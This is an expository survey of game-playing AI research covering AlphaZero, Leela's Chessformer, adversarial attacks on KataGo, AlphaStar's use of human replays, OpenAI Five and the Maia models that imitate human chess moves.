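Go suits this method unusually well because its rules treat every part of the board alike and its games have a winner. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied almost the same loop to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The program, AlphaZero, predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to account for draws. It does not use rotations or reflections, which would be wrong in chess because pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind also dropped the 400-game trials and generated every game with the latest network.

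DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with nearly identical settings and 5,000 TPUs to generate the self-play games. Each copy then played 100 games against a leading program, at one minute per move.

| Game | Training | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours, 44 million games | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours, 24 million games | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
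| Go | 34 hours, 21 million games | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo in less than two. Of its 28 chess wins, 25 were with White. Its score of 64 points out of 100 implies a lead of about 100 Elo points, much less than the 400 or so in shogi, partly because strong chess programs draw so often. The chess result is also hard to generalise because the programs ran on different types of hardware and had a fixed minute per move, so neither could spend longer on a difficult position. In Go, AlphaZero faced only the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which had far less training than the one rated 5,185.

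Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with 80,000 for AlphaZero. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best-scoring continuation and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. One badly misjudged position can therefore decide the move. AlphaZero averages the values of many positions, so the network's errors partly cancel out. Silver and colleagues offer this as one reason a learned value function could compete with a faster program whose evaluations experts had tuned by hand.

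The chess match therefore compared self-play with hand-built knowledge. DeepMind did not train the same network on human chess games, as it had done with human Go games for comparison. The AlphaZero preprint mentions two other programs that used human games. DeepChess learned to compare positions from a database of expert games and, with the help of search, reached a strong grandmaster level. Bonanza won the 2013 world computer shogi championship with an evaluation function tuned partly on expert games. These programs show that human games and search can produce very strong play, but they differ too much from AlphaZero to show which source of data is better.

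AlphaZero also rediscovered human chess knowledge, including the 12 most popular human openings, each of which it played frequently at some stage of its training. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and the patterns that emerged in the network during training. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik co-wrote the paper.

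### Chessformer and Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, has developed the method further and often finishes a close second to Stockfish in computer tournaments. Its latest large gain came from a new network, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a basic unit. A transformer uses attention to determine which units should influence one another, and attention normally needs some measure of how far apart the units are. Ordinary distance works badly in chess because a bishop can act on the opposite corner of the board while barely affecting the next square. Chessformer learns its own measure and adjusts it to each position. A separate model with the same design, Maia-3, predicts human moves.

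Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer and Leela's earlier convolutional network, which was almost the same size, into the same engine and had them play 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Chessformer was stronger by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points, with a margin of error of 7. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points under similar testing from the 14 months of work between versions 16 and 17. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also won three online events that included Stockfish, beating it in the final of one.

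Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer on a fixed set of self-play games from a Leela training run of April 2024, because generating games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method. Chessformer learned to predict the moves that the older Leela network's search had favoured in those games, and it ended up stronger than that network. Imitating a fixed record of self-play can thus produce a player better than the one that generated it, at least when the record contains the results of a search and the new network is larger, as it was here (191 million parameters against 100 million).

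### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If self-play leads to ideas that human players have missed, people may be able to learn them from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's network for such ideas. They compared the line of play its search chose with worse lines it had explored, and looked for patterns of network activity that were consistently stronger along the chosen line. They treated each pattern as a possible concept behind that line.

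Most of these patterns were not useful for teaching. To test them, the team took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of one pattern, and checked whether it then did better on new examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. The team then removed 27.1% of those left because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

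Copying can quickly pass on what self-play took a long time to find. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student network reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of self-play.

Four top grandmasters then solved positions based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with the rook, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues think people have fixed ideas about which principles apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero combines the same principles more freely.

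The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), presents the result as evidence that machines can teach people at the highest human level. The study tested only four players and measured how often they found AlphaZero's move, not whether they won more games afterwards. But their improvement suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero learned without them.

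### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

In theory, self-play should lead to play that can't be exploited. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how close KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had come to this. KataGo learned by a version of AlphaZero's method, with some hand-coded inputs, including one for ladders.

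Wang and colleagues trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what would beat this particular opponent. At first it won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The team blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

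Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo did better with more search, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move.

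The adversary is nevertheless a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo. If it played both colours equally often, its average result was about 0.95, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, whereas perfect play would have held it to zero. By this measure, KataGo was very far from an equilibrium, however well it did against ordinary opponents.

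People can use the weakness too. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional virtually certain to win. Other players have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs. In separate work that Wang and colleagues cite, a similarly trained attacker won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

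Self-play probably failed to expose the weakness because strong copies of the same program seldom build such rings against each other, and a network learns little about positions that rarely appear in its training games. Human games might not have helped, since strong human players seldom build these rings either.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the problem in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with the attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a later network that used just 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

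*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) covers another year of the contest. A new version of the attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations per move. The developer added examples of this attack to the training data in February 2024. Another version, with a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 simulations. These win rates are lower than the first adversary's, so the extra training has made KataGo harder to beat this way but has not removed the weakness.

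Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might produce more robust programs than plain self-play, though it would take more computing power. DeepMind had already used such a population to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II system.

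## What human replays did for AlphaStar in StarCraft II

DeepMind stopped using human games for Go in 2017 but used them again for StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system, AlphaStar, used recorded human games throughout its training, and the effect of removing them.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, put up buildings, produce an army and try to destroy everything the other has built. Both act at once, in real time, and each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with its own units.

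### Why random play teaches so little

At each step, AlphaStar chooses a type of action, the units that will carry it out, a target and the moment of its next action. That gives about $10^{26}$ combinations, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of these choices, but the only feedback is a win or loss at the end. AlphaStar also sees only the enemy units that its own units can see, so it has to scout or guess.

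Many strategies also work only if a player carries them out almost completely. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with aircraft, but its first, clumsy attempt to use them makes its results worse, so training pushes it back towards ground units. Random exploration is unlikely to get it past this point. If a plan needs ten particular purchases in order, and a program picks the right next one 1 time in 20, it will complete the plan in about one game in ten trillion. AlphaZero could start from random play partly because capturing a single piece already helps.

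### How AlphaStar used the replays

DeepMind first trained a policy for each race to imitate 971,000 replays from players in the top 22%, those with an MMR (a rating similar to Elo) above 3,500. It then trained the policies further on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200 MMR. In Protoss games, this raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

The policy's input included a summary, called $z$, of the strategy the human player had followed. $z$ listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the kinds of unit, building and upgrade that appeared during the game. DeepMind left $z$ blank 10% of the time, so the policy also learned to play without it.

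In the next stage AlphaStar learned from games between programs, but the human data stayed in use. One part of the training objective was, in outline,

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{human}},\,\pi_\theta).$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is the imitating policy. The second term is a *KL penalty*, which grows as the current policy's action probabilities move away from those of the imitating policy, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If people sometimes build aircraft and training has nearly stopped the program from doing so, the penalty pushes that probability back up, so the program still has chances to learn to use them. AlphaStar used the penalty to guide exploration, whereas *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) used one to keep a program's play close to human play.

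The summary $z$ guided exploration more directly. DeepMind drew a $z$ at random from the human replays and, in some games, gave the program extra reward for matching it. If the $z$ included early aircraft, the program got some reward for building them even if it lost. The program played against people without any $z$ and without search.

### Strategic cycles and the league

StarCraft's units counter one another somewhat like rock, paper and scissors, so its strategies form cycles in which plain self-play can get stuck. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million three-way cycles among AlphaStar's Protoss agents, with each agent beating the next at least 70% of the time.

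The standard remedy, *fictitious self-play*, is to train against a uniform mixture of all earlier versions, but this wastes many games on opponents that the program already beats every time. AlphaStar's version picks stored opponent $B$ for agent $A$ with a probability proportional to

$$\bigl(1-\Pr[A\text{ beats }B]\bigr)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates more on the hardest opponents. With $p=1$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of its games.

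DeepMind trained twelve agents together in a *league*, which also included frozen copies of them as opponents, almost 900 by the end. The three main agents, one for each race, had to beat every opponent in the league. Three *main exploiters* played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter could be narrow and easy for other strategies to beat, because it only had to expose a flaw that the main agents would then have to fix. Once a main exploiter beat the main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy, so each new search for weaknesses started from human play.

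A smaller experiment shows why the old opponents mattered. An agent trained by self-play alone and one that split its games between self-play and the weighted mixture had similar ratings, 1,519 and 1,540. But the self-play agent's win rate against the past version that was hardest for it to beat averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

### What happened without the human data

Vinyals and colleagues ran their comparisons on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. A bot that never acts marks zero on the scale.

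| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Trained against copies of itself, no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Trained against copies of itself, starting from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and $z$ | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters added | 1,693 |
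| The same, with league exploiters added as well | 1,824 |

Without human data, the program stayed well below the "very easy" bot. Training that started from the imitating policy scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. The penalty then added 380 points and $z$ another 140, while the two kinds of exploiter together added 284. On this test, AlphaStar benefited from competition mainly when something kept it trying the range of strategies that people use.

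DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that even with a strong league there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because each run lasted only $10^{10}$ steps. At the paper's stated speed of 50,000 steps a second, that is a little over two days, against 44 days for the full league. The ratings also favoured versions with human data, because the opponents had started from human replays and some specialised in hand-picked strategies. This bias can't explain a rating below the "very easy" bot, but it may exaggerate the gains from the penalty and $z$. The result shows that learning from scratch starts very slowly in StarCraft II, but not how strong the agent would eventually become.

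AlphaStar played in its own way despite staying close to human play. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, called its strategies and style "entirely their own". The KL penalty for departing from human play may still limit novelty to some extent. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a much smaller StarCraft II study, trained three agents, and the one without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy.

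### How strong was AlphaStar?

DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's public ladder. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. The agents trained only by imitation averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84% of ranked players. That was just above the 3,500 minimum for the replays they learned from, and far below the 6,200 of the players whose wins they trained on last. As with AlphaGo's imitation policy, copying alone produced a player near or below the bottom of the skill range it had copied.

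The full league raised the agents' average rating to about 6,050. The final agents reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings were within Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, and overall the agents placed above 99.8% of ranked players. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 people were rated above the Protoss agent and over 200 above the Zerg agent. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, averaged 6,336 over his latest 200 games, higher than all three agents.

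AlphaStar was therefore at Grandmaster level but not clearly above the best professionals, though later papers sometimes call it superhuman. In December 2018, an earlier version had won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. But that version had no camera restriction and looser limits on its actions, it could play only one race on one map, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race. When DeepMind added a prototype camera, Komincz won the follow-up game.

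The ladder games are also weak evidence of how AlphaStar would fare against someone who had studied it, as KataGo's attackers studied KataGo, because its opponents did not know whom they were playing. Komincz said he could still spot weaknesses in the final version. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports stronger evidence, though for a much simpler strategy game, in which its program beat the player widely regarded as the best ever by 189 games to 67.

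### OpenAI Five and shaped rewards

OpenAI reached champion level without human replays in Dota 2, another long video game with hidden information. Two teams of five characters fight over a map for about 45 minutes, during which the program makes some 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five started from random parameters and played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It had played about 45,000 years of Dota, by OpenAI's count, when it faced the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it beat OG 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that its opponents abandoned.

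The match used restricted rules. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI also scripted which items the agent bought and which abilities it improved.

Its training signal also included much more than wins and losses. The program gained 5 points for a win, 2.25 for destroying an outer tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 when a hero died. This is *reward shaping*, which rewards a learner for intermediate results so that it gets feedback before the game ends. OpenAI's team drew up the list at the start from its own knowledge of Dota, rewarding things that players generally agree are good.

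Some mathematical forms of reward shaping are guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged, but OpenAI's list followed them too loosely to have that guarantee. This mattered at least once, when a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same.

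Shaping of this kind also supplies human knowledge, but in much less detail than a replay. A reward for destroying a tower gives the program a goal without showing how to reach it, while a replay shows a whole attack. Both teams also gave their programs human guidance on decisions whose value may not appear until many minutes later. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI scripted the buying of items, while AlphaStar used statistics from human games to guide what to build and in what order. AlphaStar's extra reward for following $z$ is also a form of shaping, based on a human replay instead of a designer's list.

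OpenAI Five might have succeeded with less reward shaping. In a small experiment with rewards based only on wins and losses, it reached 155 on a skill scale where a scripted bot scored about 100 and the version that beat OG scored 254. A gap of 8.3 on this scale means winning about 80% of games, so the program was far better than the scripted bot but far worse than the version that beat OG. In an earlier test on a one-against-one form of the game, OpenAI (2018) found that training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower and reached semi-professional level. Shaping clearly saved a lot of time, but neither experiment ran long enough to show whether it was necessary for beating OG.

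### StarCraft agents since AlphaStar

Other StarCraft II projects have also relied on human games. Before AlphaStar, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, extracted common action sequences from an expert's games and let their program choose among those, which cut the number of choices about tenfold. The program won over 93% of games against the hardest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt AlphaStar's league at a small fraction of its scale, started from human replays and called imitation very important for a good initial policy.

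In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the exploiters specific goals and trained agents to respond to what an opponent was doing. They claim a "better and superhuman AI" with far less computing power, though they compare it with AlphaStar only in Protoss-against-Protoss games. They improved the league but did not test whether a program could reach this level starting from random play.

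Language models have also been tried as StarCraft players, usually with other software handling the fine control of units. A small fine-tuned model described in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) won five of ten games against a Gold league player but none against a Grandmaster or a professional. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) reports that no existing agent of this strategic kind learned from its own games in a structured way. Such models also learn from human writing, so even a strong one would not show what a program can learn without people. As of October 2026, no StarCraft II program trained without human data appears to have matched AlphaStar, and the short run that ended at 149 remains the most direct evidence of what happens without that data.

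## How Maia reproduces the moves and mistakes of human chess players

Maia is a family of chess networks whose whole task is to imitate human players, whereas AlphaGo and AlphaStar imitated people as a first step towards beating them. Given a position and a player's rating, Maia is meant to predict the move that this player will make, good or bad. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* because engines that play perfect-looking moves are hard for ordinary players to learn from. Chess suited the project well because programs had clearly surpassed all human players by 2005, yet people kept playing in growing numbers, and the free website Lichess had recorded over a billion of their games.

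### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a person

The usual way to make a chess engine beatable for casual players is to limit how far ahead it looks. This gets its strength about right, but its moves may still be unlike a person's. To test this, McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, keeping only games in which both players were in the same band. (The average Lichess rating is 1525.) They drew 10,000 games from each band for testing, and dropped each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

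The researchers then ran 15 versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, and found that each chose the human player's move between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version, even the one with a depth of 1, predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. The strongest version was generally the best at predicting weak players, although it plays far better than they do. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, describes the weakened versions as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

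Leela Chess Zero can also be weakened by using a network from an early stage of its self-play training. The strongest version tested matched up to 46% of human moves and the weakest at most about 26%, but none of them resembled players of a particular level. One intermediate version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A program that learns by self-play therefore does not play like humans of the same strength at each stage of its improvement. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero learned ladders in Go much later than human beginners do.

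### Nine networks for nine rating bands

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia with the same type of network as Leela, but trained it to match the moves people played instead of those favoured by a search. They trained nine networks, one per rating band, on 12 million games each. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength on that many self-play games, so a shortage of games does not explain why Maia plays so much worse. The small size of Maia's network does not explain much of its error rate either, since a far larger network predicted human moves only slightly better.

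Maia runs its network once on the current position, without searching ahead, and picks the move a human is most likely to play. Adding a small search of ten simulations lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search makes a program more likely to win, but it also makes the program reject natural-looking moves that turn out badly, which people often play.

The table shows where some of the models did best.

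| Model | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, very early version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |

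Each Maia network predicts moves most accurately for players near the rating band it was trained on, usually one band higher, and its accuracy falls steadily further away. The lowest accuracy of any Maia network is 46%, when Maia 1900 predicts players rated 1100, which equals the best result of any Leela or Stockfish version in any band. The differences between human levels are still fairly small, since Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in 65% of positions.

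A network trained on human games can find useful moves that a self-play network of similar strength misses. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired Maia 1900 with a Leela network of similar strength, both playing without search. Against a weak setting of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 40% of the points and Leela alone 35%. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained a "manager" network on game results to choose which network's move to play when the two disagreed. Its input was the position alone, without the two suggested moves, and the team scored 54%. A manager that could simulate the rest of the game against the actual opponent raised this to 80%, though much of that gain may come from the simulation, which is itself a form of search. When Maia was paired with much stronger Leela networks, the team with the trained manager no longer beat Leela alone.

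### Predicting blunders

Maia also predicts bad moves, though less reliably than good ones. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. A random guess among about 35 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. They also describe a tempting but wrong pawn move that the nine networks predict players will stop making at a rating of around 1500.

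CSSLab had thought that everyone might play a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often. If so, a network could not learn an "1100-rated style", because random blunders are unpredictable. Maia's success shows that many errors are regular enough to learn. But it still fails to predict most of the worst ones, so chance, or information the network doesn't have, also plays a large part.

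McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether a player would blunder on the next move. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish's evaluation. Half the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The network was 67.7% accurate from the board alone, and 71.7% accurate when it also had the players' ratings, the time remaining and Stockfish's score for the position.

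Another test used positions that more than ten people had reached, nearly all from openings and endgames. The network predicted whether over 10% of those people had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that this is easier than predicting a single player's blunder because grouping many decisions reduces the noise in each. A position's difficulty may be predictable even if it's unclear whether a particular player will blunder there.

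### Maia-2 puts all the ratings into one network

Nine separate networks can make inconsistent predictions. They might predict that players rated 1300 will find the right move, players rated 1400 will miss it, and players rated 1500 will find it. People don't improve like that, so the predictions are a poor guide to what a player should learn next.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The first part of the network processes the board without the ratings. Two attention blocks then use the ratings to determine how features of the position influence one another, and the output layer turns the result into move probabilities. Tang and colleagues trained the network on 169 million games, giving extra weight to games between players of different strengths, which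 the first Maia had left out.

They compared the models on the 2020 test games, in three broad groups:

| Players' rating | Best Stockfish version | Best Leela version | Best of three Maia networks | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 48.7% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 gains almost two percentage points over the best single Maia network across all three groups. But someone using the original Maia would pick the network closest to the player's rating. Taking the best of the three networks in each group gives an average of 52.4%, against 53.3% for Maia-2, a gain of less than one point. When Tang and colleagues restricted Maia-2 to the original's training data, it averaged 52.7%, a gain of only 0.3 points.

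The larger improvement was in consistency. In 27% of a large sample of positions, the probability Maia-2 gave the correct move rose with every step up the rating scale, compared with 1% for the original networks. Maia-2 also learned to give more weight to the rating of the player to move than to the opponent's. Changing the player's rating altered its first choice in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's did so in at most 6%.

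### Maia-3 and the ceiling on accuracy

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a model that predicts the next move in a game from the sequence of earlier moves, much as a language model predicts the next word. Allie started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and was then trained on 91 million Lichess games. The paper's test set of 884,049 positions from fast games has since become a shared standard.

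Maia-3 is the human-move version of Chessformer, the 2026 network design that also strengthened Leela. Monroe and colleagues tested it on Allie's positions, where each result has a margin of error of 0.1 points:

| Model | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
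| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Maia, nearest of the nine networks | 92 million in all | 51.6% |

The score for GPT-3.5 is remarkable because OpenAI built it as a general language model, not to play chess, although its training data may have included a great many games. Part of the gap between the first Maia and the newer models comes from the choice of positions. Zhang and colleagues took roughly equal numbers of games from each level, including players rated far above 1999, the top of Maia's highest rating band. Maia-3's advantage is also largest among higher-rated players.

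Another part of the improvement probably comes from the moves leading up to a position. The best move in chess almost never depends on how the position arose, but the human move often does, because people follow plans. The 2020 networks gained about 3 points from being given the previous six moves by each side. Tang and colleagues left this history out of Maia-2 because they thought its effect was small. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when Maia-3 was given the previous seven positions, and that adding more made no significant difference.

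No model can reach 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, and even one person may choose differently on another day. If a share $p(a \mid s)$ of players choose move $a$ in position $s$, the best single guess is the most popular move, so the highest possible accuracy is the average over positions of

$$\max_a \, p(a \mid s).$$

Suppose 70 players in 100 choose move A in a position and 30 choose move B. A model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time, but two players picked at random from this group choose the same move only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A model can therefore predict a player's moves more often than another player of equal skill would match them. So Maia-3's score of 57.1% doesn't mean that it plays like a person in 57.1% of positions and unlike one in the rest.

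Nobody knows the maximum accuracy with which a model could predict human moves, because most positions occur only once, so there is no way to count how often players choose each move. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the size of their model, Allie, barely helped, and concluded that the number of available games was the main limit. Maia-3 then did better with less than a quarter of the parameters, so Allie had not reached the maximum. The maximum accuracy also rises when a model has more information about the player. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on one person's games improved predictions of that person's moves.

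The project has also extended its range, and the Maia Chess website now offers a network for any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. Others have built on the same idea. For example, *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) presents a program that lets a user set the playing strength and opening with a written instruction.

### The bots play above the level they copy

Three of the original networks play on Lichess as bots, and they have higher ratings than the people they learned from.

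| Bot | Players it learned from | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1487 in blitz, 1582 in classical |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1662 in rapid |

The blitz figure comes from *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on chess programs, and the others come from the bots' Lichess pages. A rating of 1487 is about 340 points above the middle of the band that Maia 1100 copied, which implies a score of about 87% against a typical player in that band. Maia 1500 is only about 110 points above the middle of its band. The comparison is rough because Lichess rates each speed of play separately and the figures date from different times, but both bots rate above the middle of the band they copied.

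Anderson and colleagues explain that playing Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Maia may also make fewer mistakes because its training data leave out moves made in the last 30 seconds on the clock, so it has not learned the errors people make when they are nearly out of time.

The imitation policies of AlphaGo and AlphaStar did the opposite, playing near or below the level of the weakest players they had copied. One likely reason is that they copied much stronger players. Strong players often choose moves by calculating ahead, which a network without search cannot fully reproduce. Weak players' results suffer more from scattered mistakes, which a network avoids by always playing the most common move. Maia 1500's smaller lead fits this explanation, though two bots are too few to establish it.

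### What Maia-2 retains when it plays badly

When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it may play a bad move because it fails to represent something important in the position, or it may represent it and play the bad move anyway. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested these two explanations in *Playing Dumb*. Maia-2 suits this test because the same network plays at every level, so researchers can change only the rating setting.

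A search of Lichess games with Stockfish evaluations found 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting, switches to the engine's best move at some higher setting, and does not switch back.

Jiao and colleagues then defined 172 chess concepts, each a yes-or-no fact that a program can check from the board. Most concern a single square, for example whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover features such as forks, pins and exposed kings. For each concept and each of the 11 rating settings, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that answers yes or no based on a weighted sum of 1,024 numbers from inside the network. They trained and tested the probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

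The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across rating settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network represents these facts in much the same way at both.

Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The first part of the network analyses the board before the ratings are used, so the attention blocks receive the same information at every rating setting, and the probes show that the blocks do not remove it. The 172 concepts also require no look-ahead. In earlier probes, Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2 represented Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which depends on many features, more accurately at higher settings. Some kinds of knowledge may therefore change with the setting, even if awareness of immediate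 threats does not.

A probe shows only that information is present, not that the network could use it to choose a move. To test that, Jiao and colleagues froze the whole network except its output layer, which gives each move a score using

$$W z_e(s) + b.$$

Here $z_e(s)$ is the list of 1,024 internal numbers for position $s$ at rating setting $e$, and $W$ and $b$ are the output layer's adjustable weights. The researchers trained a new output layer for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, using the best move as the correct answer at every rating setting. The internal numbers stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from using them differently.

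In a second experiment, the researchers changed the network's activations without changing its weights. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features, and amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept. The table gives the share of new positions in which each version chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Amplified features | New output layer |
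|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
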